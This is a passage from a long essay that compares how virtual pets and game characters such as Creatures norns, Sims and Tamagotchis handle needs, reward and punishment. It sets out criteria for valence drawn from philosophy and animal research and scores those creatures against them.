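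Neglect has a lasting effect on a Tamagotchi, and scolding seems to have one too, because adults raised with complete discipline no longer make false calls. The program produces this apparent learning by looking up two counts in a table. Scolding isn't connected to any particular action, so the player can't use it to teach the pet anything else. The pet never looks for food when it is hungry. Its odds in the guessing game range from 31.25% to 68.75%, depending only on its form, and don't improve with practice.

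The counts are an incomplete record of the player's conduct. KuchipatchiPod found that a player who had fully disciplined one of the teenage forms could leave it sick for hours, in its own droppings and with the lights on, and it would still become one of the better adults.

### The Sims: needs that choose

In *The Sims*, designed by Will Wright, the members of a simulated household look after themselves when the player gives no orders. *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001) describes how they decide what to do. Each Sim has needs for energy, comfort, food, hygiene, a toilet, pleasant surroundings, company and fun, as well as a general mood. The information about how to meet these needs is stored in the objects in the house. A toilet, for example, includes the procedure for using it, a check on whether a Sim can currently use it, and an *advertisement*,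 a number for how much it offers to satisfy a particular need. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, Wright adapted the idea from his earlier ant simulation, in which ants responded to pheromone markers.

The toilet's advertisement for the bladder need goes up to 70. Feeding the fish in an aquarium offers 1 to 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. Advertisements can weaken with distance. According to a video transcribed on Amara, a Sim then weighs the advertised numbers against its own needs.

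In this example, the values for the toilet and the fish are real, but the other values and the scoring rule are illustrative. Each need has an urgency from 0 (fully met) to 1 (desperate), and an action's score is its advertised value multiplied by the need's urgency. The Sim is moderately playful, so the fish offer 6 points of fun.

| Action | Advertised value | Urgency at noon | Score at noon | Urgency at one | Score at one |
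|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the toilet | 70 bladder | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Feed the fish | 6 fun | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Eat from the fridge | 40 hunger | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 8 |

At noon the Sim feeds the fish, and at one o'clock it goes to the toilet. For the least playful kind of Sim, feeding the fish would score only 0.9 at noon, so that Sim would eat instead. The moderately playful Sim would also eat if the aquarium were far enough away to halve the score for feeding the fish.

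Sims that always chose the highest-scoring option were too good at running their own lives. "Almost anything the player did was worse than the Sims running on autopilot," Wright told PC Gamer. Maxis, the developer, therefore made each Sim choose at random from its best few options. Players can also see some of the numbers, such as the "Hunger: 5" rating in an oven's catalogue entry (Grand Text Auto, 2008).

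Needs also affect how a Sim looks and whether it survives. Maxis' *Jefferson Spectrum of Challenge*, a design document that used the game's working title, calls for a person to fidget or act weak with hunger when a need is low, and to faint or die when starving. Another design document, Maxis' *Jefferson* (1997), defines happiness over four periods, from the present moment to a whole lifetime. According to Forbus and Wright, Sims choose whatever maximizes their current happiness, rather than their lifetime average, which sounds more like a measure of how well someone's life is going.

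Forbus and Wright also built the Joy Booth, a modified shower that offered plenty of company, fun and good mood. Sims used it so much that they neglected their friends and lost sleep, and in early versions they kept using it until they collapsed. The designers called it "a kind of SimHeroin". The comparison is imperfect because a drug user's craving usually grows with use, while the booth's advertisement stays the same however often a Sim steps inside. Forbus and Wright suggested a version with a growing addiction as an exercise for readers.

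An object's advertised benefits are also separate from its actual effects. Forbus and Wright entered the booth's advertisements in one panel, but they wrote the actual increases in fun, company and mood into the routine that runs when a Sim steps out. If they had left out the increases, Sims would presumably have kept queueing for a useless booth, just as they would keep visiting the empty fridge. A norn would gradually learn to stop using such a booth.

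Sims gain skills with experience, and their relationships strengthen or weaken. But in the mechanism that Forbus and Wright describe, how well an action met a need does not affect that action's score next time.

### Black and White: feedback that trains

In *Black and White* (2001), the player is a god who raises a huge animal called the creature. Wexler's central point in *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2002) is that the creature learns to predict how the player will react, and an article in *Game Developer* supports this. Wexler's paper is a second-hand source, a student essay that relies on an account by Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer.

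A hungry creature looks up hunger in a table and finds that it should look for something to eat. It knows from birth that eating relieves hunger, but not which things are food. In Wexler's example, it takes a bite out of a fence. The fence tastes horrible and hardly relieves its hunger, so the creature changes its beliefs about food and stops eating fences. It would give up on the empty fridge for the same reason.

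The player can train the creature too, by stroking or slapping it after it finishes an action. This changes its estimate of how good an idea the action was. The creature also learns by following orders and by watching villagers, other creatures and the player.

The creature turns this feedback into a *decision tree*, a series of questions that ends in a yes or a no. Wexler gives an example, taken from Evans, in which the creature has attacked nine towns and received feedback between −1.0 and +0.4 for each attack. All four attacks on friendly towns got −1.0, while the five on enemy towns averaged 0. The strength of a town's defenses predicts the feedback much less well, with averages of −0.53 for weak defenses, −0.27 for medium and −0.53 for strong. The tree's first question is therefore whether the town is friendly, and if it is, the creature decides not to attack.

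Among the enemy towns, defenses matter more. The attack on the weakly defended town received feedback of +0.4, while those on the strongly defended towns received −0.2 and −0.4. Attacks on the two towns with medium defenses received +0.2 and 0.0, so the tree has to separate those towns by tribe. The tree is built with Ross Quinlan's ID3 algorithm, which at each step picks the question that leaves the least *entropy*, a measure of how mixed the feedback is within each group.

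*Black and White* links each piece of feedback to one action and a short description of its target. The decision tree lets the creature apply what it learned from past slaps to towns it has never seen. A norn generalises more crudely from what it learns.

A norn learns from a slap at least partly through pain. In Wexler's account, a slap changes the creature's estimate of an action without involving pain or any other need. Lionhead Studios, the developer, may have given the creature a pain variable that Wexler left out. Going by his description, though, the creature learns more like a norn when it bites a fence than when it is slapped, because its own hunger determines what it learns from the bite.

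The villagers in the same game are far simpler. A villager the player puts down next to a tree will chop wood until he dies unless something interrupts him.

### Petz, Galapagos, Nintendogs and the colony games

Most other virtual pets are harder to classify because most developers have kept their code private. The subject is also under-researched, according to *Purr-ogrammed love*, a review of 45 articles on virtual pets by Dodd, Fowler and Lottridge.

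Players of *Dogz* and *Catz*, later sold together as *Petz*, give their animals treats for good behavior and squirt them with a spray bottle for bad behavior. The treats and squirts are training signals if they change what the animals do afterwards. Without the code, it is hard to tell how long any changes last or whether hunger affects them.

*Galapagos* (1997) is a similar case. The player tries to get an insect-like creature named Mendel through a dangerous world but can't steer it. The developer, Anark, advertised that Mendel learned from experience, using a proprietary method. If it did, injuries were probably training signals, but no public account of the mechanism is as detailed as the one for norns.

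The puppies in *Nintendogs* (2005) get hungry, thirsty and dirty, and a neglected one may run away for a while, though none ever dies. They learn voice commands when the player repeats a word as the puppy does a trick. There is no public evidence that hunger affects this learning. As far as anyone can tell from playing, the needs are mostly display meters and the learning is a separate system.

*RimWorld* (2018) is easier to check, because people who modify the game can read much of its code. The player manages a group of colonists stranded on a distant planet. As a colonist gets hungrier or more tired, eating or sleeping moves up their list of priorities, so hunger and tiredness are choice needs. Pain lowers a colonist's mood, as do bad memories until they expire. A colonist in a very bad mood may stop obeying and wander off or start a fight. But colonists don't learn to avoid whatever injured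 them.

In *Dwarf Fortress* (2006), dwarves have needs such as prayer, drink and company, and they work less well when these go unmet. Strong memories can permanently change a dwarf's personality, which affects how the dwarf reacts to later events. This is different from learning which actions turn out well. The game's code is closed, so players rely mostly on the developers' remarks and their own tests for the details.

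### Why designers left out the learning

In a norn, relieving a bodily need produces the signal that trains the brain, and genes determine which events bring relief. None of these other games is known to have this combination. In *The Sims*, needs affect a Sim's choices but don't train it. The creature in *Black and White* learns from how well its desires are satisfied, but Wexler describes nothing to suggest that it inherits a body chemistry that could mutate.

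One reason is that players may not notice the difference. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, Brown, who worked on *The Sims 2*, argued that players usually take complicated hidden computation for random behavior, "so don't bother", and that what counts is seeming intelligent. Wright used the term "Simulator Effect" for players' tendency to imagine a simulation to be much richer than it is, and if they also imagine the characters' inner life, a designer gains little by building one.

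Complex characters are also hard to tune. Even with fixed advertisements, Forbus and Wright found it easy to make an addictive object and much harder to make a set of objects that produced natural-looking behavior. Tuning is even harder when characters learn, because the designer no longer decides what they will find attractive. Some norns in *Creatures 2*, for example, forgot how to eat, and Steve Grand has run into similar trouble in his current project.

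### Grand's later work and a newer imitator

In 2011 Grand raised money on Kickstarter for a successor called *Grandroids*. According to How We Get To Next's *Robots vs Animals*, he promised "real alien life forms" made from networks of virtual brain cells. The project is now called *Phantasia*. Grand wrote on its introductory page, *Φαντασία*, that he wanted to find out how neurons and chemicals can come to imagine the future. This would be a large step beyond norns. In the forum post *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, a member recalled an explanation, probably Grand's own, that norns could react but not really think.

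*Phantasia* is available only in part. Around spring 2025, Grand announced in *We're back in business!* that Kickstarter backers and paying members could download an early version. He warned that the animals walked into walls, became fixated on things and "still have trouble even learning to eat". Fern, an early player, couldn't get the animals to do much with mushrooms except kick them. Grand blamed hundreds of interacting genetic, chemical and neural settings, and wrote that it was sometimes hard to tell what was going on inside the animals. He later published a larger update but withdrew it, explaining in Phantasia's *Build 0.1.0* that it wasn't ready. The update was still withdrawn in April 2026.

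Grand's notes on the updates partly explain how the animals learn. Their brains have a layer for *affect*, or feeling, whose signals reinforce actions. Phantasia's *Project Dashboard* lists a bug in which these signals did not always reach the action that had most likely caused them. Susceptibility was meant to solve the same problem in norns. Grand rewrote this part to use short-term and long-term memory. He also made attention depend more on *salience*, how much something stands out, and less on valence. For the withdrawn update, he changed how neurons in the affect layer learn and returned to a technique he had invented for *Creatures* thirty years earlier.

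These notes show that *Phantasia* has training signals and that Grand thinks of some of them as valence, but not which needs produce the signals or how a blow or an injury would affect later choices. *Creatures* remains the better test case until Grand documents *Phantasia*'s biology in more detail, as he has said he will.

*Precursors*, a project by Multiverse Studios, borrows from *Creatures* more openly and calls its animals Norns. The developer's *The 48 Chemicals That Make a Norn Feel* describes a body chemistry that includes drives for pain, hunger, thirst and fatigue. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, receives a description of how the animal feels based on its chemical levels, but can't change those levels. The developer defends this design by arguing that "a Norn that generates 'hungry' is playing a hungry Norn", while one with falling glucose and a high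 hunger drive really is hungry, at least within the simulation.

Anything an animal in Multiverse Studios' game says about its feelings is at best a readout of its chemistry. As in *Creatures*, the names of the chemicals don't prove that the animals feel anything. The studio's *Biochemistry* lists definite effects for some of them. Mating, for instance, requires a mating drive above 0.6 in both animals. The list also describes a chemical named glutamate as driving learning, but that doesn't establish whether pain makes an animal avoid whatever hurt it. It is unclear whether the game has been released.

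## Which signs of good or bad feeling to look for

Philosophers and animal researchers have proposed lists of signs that would be better evidence of feeling than the names designers give to their variables. The lists largely overlap, probably because they all start from human pain and pleasure, and they differ mainly in how much a state must do before it counts as valence. Consciousness needs separate evidence. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes one way to get it, by working out what each scientific theory of consciousness implies for a machine.

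### A state of the right kind

Williams set out to check claims that language models have something like pleasure and pain, using criteria from research on humans and other animals. The "thin" criteria concern the state itself and what triggers it.

Valence has to be *occurrent*, meaning it is happening now. The pain of a stubbed toe starts suddenly and fades slowly, while your belief that stubbing a toe hurts lasts for years and isn't unpleasant to have. The state must also be *signed*, so that something in it separates pleasant from unpleasant, and *graded*, so that it can be stronger or weaker. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether the brain uses one scale with a zero point or separate scales for pleasant and unpleasant, so having separate signals for good and bad doesn't disqualify a creature.

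The triggers must be systematic, though they can depend on context. Food is more pleasant to a hungry person than to a full one, and heat feels good to someone who is cold but bad to someone who is hot. Someone who knew enough about the creature's history and bodily condition could roughly predict its reaction. The state must also arise spontaneously, before anyone asks about it.

Many states without valence could meet these criteria. A desire can push someone towards a goal without feeling like anything. A person can believe that gold is valuable without taking pleasure in the thought, and an actor can keep track of how much pain a character is in while feeling fine. Williams found that the states researchers have identified in language models meet the thin criteria, but that most of the "thick" ones remain untested. The thick criteria are a particular role in motivation, a common currency,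 "mineness" and an influence on the rest of thinking.

### What the state has to bring about

Pleasure makes a creature want more of whatever is going on, and displeasure makes it want less. Stronger feelings have a greater effect, although other motives can outweigh them. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue that pleasant and unpleasant states carry much more information about behavior than about the world. They conclude that such states work like commands ("less of this!") rather than judgements ("this is bad"). Butlin leaves open which view is right, since both sides can agree on what such a state must do.

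His own account is more exact about which responses count. Touching a bruise feels bad, and you stop. A beautiful view feels good, and you stay or come back. You back away from a rearing cobra. Each of these responses treats something as good or bad, as would learning to avoid touching the bruise in future.

Two of Butlin's contrast cases matter for any creature that learns from punishment. In the simplest kind of neural network, signals pass once from input to output. During training, a reward arrives after the pass, and a program adjusts the connections. The reward didn't affect how the network processed the input, so if an experience would have to occur during the pass, nothing in the network evaluated that input as good or bad. Butlin doesn't rule out every experience caused by reward. Some networks receive their past rewards as part of their input, so a reward can affect what they do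 next. A punishment signal that only adjusts connections is therefore weaker evidence of feeling than one that also affects what the creature is doing or attending to at the time.

His other case is a network that calculates a value for each available action. Although these *action values* look like evaluations, they come at the end of the process, and their only effect is to make the system act. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation. An urge to leave a stuffy room is not itself pleasant or unpleasant, though the stuffiness may be. He seems to regard AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a better candidate for valence. One of its networks evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations influence which move it makes. It uses no reward signal and does no learning during play, so a creature that has stopped learning could still have valence.

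### Weighing one thing against another

A feeling that serves as a common currency could guide a decision or the learning that follows it. In Williams's example, you might choose between two restaurants by noticing which one feels better to think about. Or a bad dinner might feel unpleasant in proportion to how bad it was, making you less likely to go back. A stored rating of the restaurant would not be valence in either case, because it isn't occurrent.

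Consistent choices aren't enough to show that a creature compares its options on an internal scale of value. An observer can assign numbers to the options of anyone who chooses consistently, but those numbers may not correspond to anything inside the chooser. Even a real internal scale might have nothing to do with feeling, since a calm chess player can follow the changing value of a position without enjoying or minding the changes.

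Animal researchers test whether an animal weighs different goods and harms on a common scale by looking for *motivational trade-offs*, in which it gives up some of one good, or accepts some harm, depending on what it gets in return. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) cites work on how people weigh cold against exertion or money, and describes trade-offs in animals as some evidence of pleasure and pain, but inconclusive evidence.

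The best guide to this evidence is *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025), which reviews the main experiments. In one, thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The amount they drank changed smoothly with the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness, and the experimenters could predict it for combinations they had not tried. In another, bumblebees chose between a cool feeder and an unpleasantly hot one. They avoided the heat when both feeders held equally sweet food, but most accepted it when the hot feeder's food was much sweeter. The bees had to choose before landing, so they must have relied on memory or learned associations. In a follow-up, ten bees showed the same pattern when the feeders were empty.

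The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, makes trade-offs too. It will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food, and does so more readily when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm hasn't eaten for a few hours. In some cases the whole decision takes three neurons, two that detect the chemicals and one that combines their signals. Brown and Birch found no sign that the worm represents the food, the barrier or itself. They conclude that merely summing attractions and repulsions is poor evidence of feeling, though they don't conclude that the worm feels nothing.

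Trade-offs can arise with or without feeling. A creature might deliberate consciously, have competing feelings, or have its attention captured by one feeling. It might act on habits formed by earlier pleasant and unpleasant experiences. But it might also follow a fixed rule, have unconscious states that suppress one another, or act on habits formed by an unconscious reward signal. The last possibility is a serious problem for judging any creature that learns by reinforcement, because habits trained by a felt signal could look identical to habits trained by an unfelt one.

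Brown and Birch consider a trade-off better evidence when the creature weighs representations of things in the world, combines several senses or draws on the past, and when the weighing interacts with attention and memory. The evidence is also better if a fast, centralised way of deciding takes over as the stimulus gets more intense. Rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees show some of these features, but the worm shows none.

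In an earlier commentary on crustaceans, Brown doubted that pain serves as a currency for weighing needs against each other, even in humans. Pain might instead capture attention and crowd out competing needs, which would make careful trade-offs harder. People in pain get worse at simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones. So if a creature stops weighing its options when badly hurt, that isn't evidence against pain, and a fair list of signs has to count captured attention as well as smooth trade-offs.

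### Seeking relief and tending wounds

People act on their surroundings to escape pain, but they also act on the pain itself, for example by taking a tablet for a headache even though it may not treat the cause. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, calls this feature *self-reflexivity* and cites injured fish that dosed themselves with painkillers and preferred places where a local anaesthetic was available.

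Williams proposes a test for language models that would suit any creature whose internal states an experimenter can change. The subject gets three buttons. One makes the suspected state more positive, one makes it more negative and one does nothing. If the state works like valence, the subject should come to press the improving button repeatedly, and should try harder to improve the state when it starts out worse off. The result is clearest if the button changes nothing else. If it both healed an injury and lowered pain, the experimenter could not tell which effect the creature wanted.

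After small electric shocks, hermit crabs tend the affected area and inspect their shells. For a day afterwards, they are also more willing to investigate and move into other shells. It takes a stronger shock to drive a crab out of a good shell than out of a poor one. Wound-tending alone could be a reflex, but it is more persuasive as a sign of feeling when the crab's preferences also change in ways that outlast the shock and depend on what else is available.

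### Whose feeling it is, and what else it changes

"Mineness", the sense in which a feeling is one's own, is the hardest of the thick criteria to define. Being in pain is different from knowing that someone else is in pain or playing a character who is. Researchers at Anthropic found that a language model used the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of people in stories. Williams considers this evidence against treating those patterns as the model's feelings, but not conclusive evidence.

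A rare condition called pain asymbolia suggests that mineness may be part of what makes pain bad. People with it can sense damage to their bodies, and know they are damaged, without being distressed. According to one explanation Campero reports, their brains fail to assign the pain to the self. But mineness is too easy for a very simple creature to satisfy, since even a thermometer registers only its own temperature. The criterion is informative only if the creature has a model of itself that could include the state or leave it out.

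Valence also biases the rest of thinking. Williams describes four effects known from humans and other animals:

- Bad moods draw attention to new or negative things.
- Memories that match the current mood come to mind more easily.
- Ambiguous signs look worse to an animal in a bad state. Experimenters train animals to approach one cue for a reward and to avoid another that brings punishment, and then present something in between.
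- Losing a reward has a greater effect on an animal that is already in a bad state.

These effects come mostly from moods and lasting emotions. A brief pain may not produce all of them, so a creature could lack them and still have momentary pains.

### Thirteen proposals about computation

Campero's report collects 13 proposals about what valenced experience consists of. The labels below are simplified.

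| Proposal | What pain or pleasure would be |
|---|---|
| Anticipating outcomes | A score for predicted results of actions, with pain as the gap between the present state and the goal |
| Link between feeling and thought | An evaluation that connects perception to goal-directed choice |
| Internal reinforcement | The signal that trains the higher, cognitive level of control |
| Liking and wanting | The output of a "liking" system that is separate from the system that pursues things |
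| Nested prediction | The work of a model that predicts the errors of another model in the same brain |
| Conscious Turing Machine | Information intense enough to take over short-term memory |
| Cost of bidding | A price that competing parts of the mind pay to prove their confidence |
| Layers of self | An evaluation of bodily signals as states of oneself |
| Imperativism | A command more than a description |
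| Threshold | A damage signal that has passed a certain intensity |
| Appraisal | An evaluation of what an event means for the organism |
| Predictive processing | Predictions about the body, or the rate at which their errors shrink |
| Animal criteria | Damage detection, integration, trade-offs and associative learning |

Counting how many of these proposals a creature satisfies would be a mistake, because some are meant as necessary conditions, others as sufficient ones, and several only describe one way a brain might produce feeling. Their supporters also disagree about which animals qualify. Supporters of the first proposal think fruit flies do, while supporters of nested prediction exclude insects and octopuses. The threshold proposal is easy to satisfy, because a programmer can add a cutoff to any number.

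Campero also identifies four features that recur across the literature: motivational role, comparison through trade-offs, self-reflexivity and mineness. Williams has nearly the same list but cites Campero on mineness, so the two lists aren't wholly independent.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more permissive approach. The model combines 13 perspectives on consciousness. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, and those estimates raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. One perspective, "simple valence", treats flexible responses to good and bad things as strong evidence of consciousness, without requiring complex thought or self-reflection. This perspective deliberately takes apparent signs of valence at face value, even though a designer could have built a system to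 display them.

Evaluative cognition, the ability to assess things as good or bad, counts most on this perspective. Its strength rating corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 if a system has the feature and 0.3 if it lacks it. Suppose we start with a one-in-six chance that a system is conscious (odds of 1 to 5). The probability would rise to about 57% (odds of 6.7 to 5) if we were certain the system had evaluative cognition, and fall to about 6% (odds of 0.3 to 5) if we were certain it did not. Both results depend heavily on the starting point, which Shiller and colleagues chose for illustration.

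The simple valence perspective raised the probability for chickens and, less strongly, for the language models of 2024. It lowered the probability for ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. So even a lenient approach can distinguish a scripted program from an animal. Some of the model's indicators would still be useless for games, such as fear-like hiding, which is easy to animate. Others are much more useful, such as whether a system quickly revises the value it places on something when circumstances change.

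Shiller and colleagues also warn against counting the same evidence twice. They cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Similarly, if one learning rule makes a creature pass two tests, the second pass adds little evidence.

### Which signal would be the feeling

Even if a creature has something like valence, it isn't obvious which internal signal would correspond to it. It could be the level of a need, a change in that level, or the difference between what happened and what the creature expected.

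In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define drive as the level of need and reward as a fall in that level. With this reward as *r*, the prediction error explained earlier, δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), is the difference between the outcome and what the creature expected.

The candidates give different answers in ordinary cases:

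| Situation | Level of need | Change in need | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry dog gets the meal it expected, but is still a little hungry | Bad, but less so | Good | Neutral |
| It finds its bowl unexpectedly empty | Bad | Neutral | Bad |
| It has a steady pain that it has come to expect | Bad | Neutral | Neutral |

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness as the prediction error. They set consciousness aside and looked for a definition that depends only on what the agent can know and doesn't change arbitrarily with the scale of its rewards. Reward itself doesn't meet these conditions. If we add 10 to every reward, the best actions stay the same, but an agent whose happiness was its reward would become much happier.

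The prediction error avoids the problem once the agent has adjusted. With γ = 0.9, an extra 10 at every step adds 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to the value of every situation. The new error is

(*r* + 10) + 0.9(*V*(*s′*) + 100) − (*V*(*s*) + 100) = *r* + 0.9*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

which is the same as before, because 10 + 90 − 100 = 0.

This definition also fits some human cases. In Daswani and Leike's example, a passenger on a plane gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but she now expects a much worse future, so she is unhappy. A less welcome result is that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however good or terrible that world is.

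Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 participants made small gambles and rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, against 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. These data don't show which model is better, because the gambles had an expected reward close to zero and so the two models predicted nearly the same thing.

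The prediction error is a poor sign of pain, though, because someone with chronic pain may know exactly how the next hour will feel and still hurt. Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward and use the prediction error only for happiness. Their objection to reward is also weaker for a creature with separate reward and punishment signals, because adding a constant amount to one of them could change what the creature learns.

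The level of a need explains lasting pain better than a change in that level does, but it doesn't explain pleasure, since a fully met need is merely absent. Perhaps valence in animals involves both level and change. Brain measurements may not help much yet. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a study of salt appetite, notes that it is unclear whether the relevant neural traces represent the body's state or the drive calculated from it.

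A fair assessment should test the level of a need, such as hunger, separately from the reward or punishment signal. If a creature's hunger level passes half the tests and its punishment signal passes the other half, the creature should not get full credit unless something in it connects the two. Otherwise, two simple mechanisms could together pass every test for a feeling even though no single state passes them all.

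### How strict to be

Specificity remains a problem, and some recent proposals are very loose. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that learning needs a signal with a positive or negative direction, and that this direction is the signal's felt quality. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) attributes rudimentary valence even to single cells, because they move towards useful chemicals and away from harmful ones, though it does not equate valence with feeling. At the other extreme, a definition that requires nested prediction might exclude octopuses, and many people would consider that too strict.

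Williams doubts that any one level of detail is correct and thinks the right level depends on why we are asking. A convincing imitation of panic could matter as much as real panic if we are worried that a machine might do damage. For a norn, the relevant worry is that it might suffer, and then its internal organization matters more than its behavior. Since nobody knows which tests a creature must pass to count as feeling, it makes sense to separate the easy tests from the demanding ones and report which ones it passes. A single total would hide the difference between a creature that passes only the easy tests and one that passes several hard ones.

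The tests should also separate cases that we can already judge with some confidence. Thermostats and rats both respond to temperature, so that response is no use as a test. Choosing based on past experience is more useful, because rats and bees do it and thermostats don't.

### The working list

The list has ten items, four basic ones followed by six demanding ones. A creature can pass an item fully, partly or not at all, or there may be too little evidence to say. Labels, facial expressions and scripted words don't count toward any item by themselves. The list leaves out metabolism and a living body because the claim that feeling requires them is a separate objection.

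| Item | What the creature needs | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A present state | An internal signal that is good or bad, varies in strength and rises and falls with events | Without one, there is nothing that could be the feeling |
| 2. Regular triggers | The state arises by itself and depends on both events and the creature's condition | Animal feelings do this, and it excludes states that appear only when someone asks |
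| 3. Immediate motivation | The state makes the creature continue, stop, approach or withdraw, and does so more strongly as it gets more intense | This is the role that theories of valence agree on most |
| 4. Learning about a target | The state changes how the creature later treats the action, situation or thing involved | It shows that the creature evaluates something in particular |
| 5. Further processing | The state feeds into attention, evaluation or choice, and does more than trigger an action or adjust connections | It separates valence from habits and bare training signals, though Butlin is unsure that it is required |
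| 6. Flexible trade-offs | The creature weighs different needs or harms using what it represents or remembers; a bare sum of signals earns partial credit | It tests for a common currency without treating a three-neuron circuit as equal to a rat |
| 7. Relief and care of injuries | The creature learns to seek whatever eases the state, or protects an injured part in a flexible way | Seeking relief is hard to explain unless the state itself matters to the creature |
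| 8. Learned expectation | Signs of coming good or harm gain value, and an unexpected loss has an effect | Several theories tie valence to prediction, and animals respond to more than present damage |
| 9. Bias in thinking | The state alters attention, memory or the reading of ambiguous signs | Pain and moods do this in animals, and designers are less likely to have copied it for show |
| 10. Mineness | The creature has a model of itself that includes the state and keeps it apart from the states of others | It separates having a feeling from representing or acting one |

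## Scoring a norn, a Sim and a Tamagotchi

The scores below are for a standard norn from the first *Creatures*, a Sim from the original *The Sims* and the original Tamagotchi. They are judgements based on designers' and players' descriptions of how each creature works, not scores from a published assessment. Another assessor could reasonably score several of them a step higher or lower.

### Taking the names away

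An assessor who knows that a norn has a chemical called "pain" is likely to score the norn generously. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised his fellow AI researchers for fooling themselves with names like this. In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that represents happiness being a state of mind as a link between two labels. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program no longer seems to know much about happiness.

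*Creatures* makes this renaming test easy, because inside the game a chemical is only a number from 0 to 255. Zucconi (2020), in *The AI of Creatures*, shows the command that injects a norn with progesterone, and the hormone appears in it as "66". With the names removed, a slap works like this:

- The slap releases G1, which turns into equal amounts of G2 and G3.
- G3 strengthens the inhibitory connections that have just carried a signal to the chosen action.
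- G2 is one of thirteen numbers that the brain takes as input, and it falls with time.
- If G4 arrives while G2 is present, the two cancel out and leave G5, which strengthens excitatory connections.

This still describes a creature that learns to avoid things and a state that outlasts the blow. But it gives no reason to call G2 "pain" rather than "boredom", since all thirteen drives have the same pair of reactions. The drives differ mainly in what raises them and in the inborn instincts tied to them. Of the 19 instincts on Zucconi's list, three are responses to boredom and none is a response to pain. An assessor with only the renamed diagram might well conclude that boredom mattered more to a norn than injury.

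If a creature's description sounds dull after renaming, that isn't evidence against feeling. A description of a rat's pain pathways would sound just as dull if every nerve had a code number, and rats almost certainly feel pain. Renaming only removes the impression of feeling that came from the labels, and the creature's mechanism can still be evidence of feeling.

Cries and faces need the same treatment. The original Tamagotchi sometimes beeps when it needs nothing, and Confused Norns look shocked when their chemistry corresponds to happiness. In both cases the display occurs without the state it is supposed to express, so it can't count as evidence of that state.

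### The scores

The norn has two columns because its pain level and its learning chemicals are separate candidates for a feeling. For the Sim, the candidate is its set of needs and the "happiness" number the game calculates from them. For the Tamagotchi, it is the rows of hearts.

| Item | Norn: level of pain | Norn: Reward and Punishment | Sim | Tamagotchi | What would change a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
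| 1. A present state | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | A Tamagotchi that behaved differently when its hearts were empty |
| 2. Regular triggers | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Pain in a norn that depended on its condition as well as on the blow |
| 3. Immediate motivation | Partly met | Met | Met | Not met | An inborn tendency in norns to withdraw when in pain |
| 4. Learning about a target | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | A Sim that gave up on a fridge that never fed it |
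| 5. Further processing | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | A norn brain that took in the level of Punishment and used it |
| 6. Flexible trade-offs | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | A norn that refused costly food because it remembered cheaper food elsewhere |
| 7. Relief and care of injuries | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | A norn that sought a painkiller that produced no Reward |
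| 8. Learned expectation | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | A missing meal that had an effect of its own |
| 9. Bias in thinking | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met | A norn in pain that became warier of things it was unsure about |
| 10. Mineness | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Separate records of the creature's own pain and another's |

The norn's Reward and Punishment pass all four basic items but fail most of the demanding ones. Its level of pain does poorly on the basic items but gets partial credit on three of the demanding ones. Merging the two columns and keeping the better score in each row would make the norn look more impressive than either column does alone.

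The two signals are connected closely enough to earn some credit for the combination, but not closely enough to turn two partial scores into a full one. The same reaction makes pain and Punishment in equal amounts, and pain is one of the ingredients of Reward when relief comes. In between, Punishment trains the brain while the pain lingers and affects choices. That separation doesn't disqualify the norn, since people with pain asymbolia show that human pain has separable parts too. Overall, the norn deserves the four basic items and partial credit on items 5 to 7.

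### The basic items

Reward strengthens the connections that favor an action and Punishment strengthens those that oppose it, so they count as a signed pair even though they are two chemicals instead of one scale. Both vary in amount and respond to events as they happen.

They also depend on the norn's condition, since a meal makes more Reward in a hungry norn than in a full one. But they don't depend on its history the way an animal's feelings do. Williams mentions the Garcia effect, in which an animal that fell ill after eating a food is nauseated by it for a while, even if it used to find the food delicious. A norn that ate something poisonous could learn to leave food alone. But if it ate the same food again when equally hungry, the reaction would make as much Reward as before.

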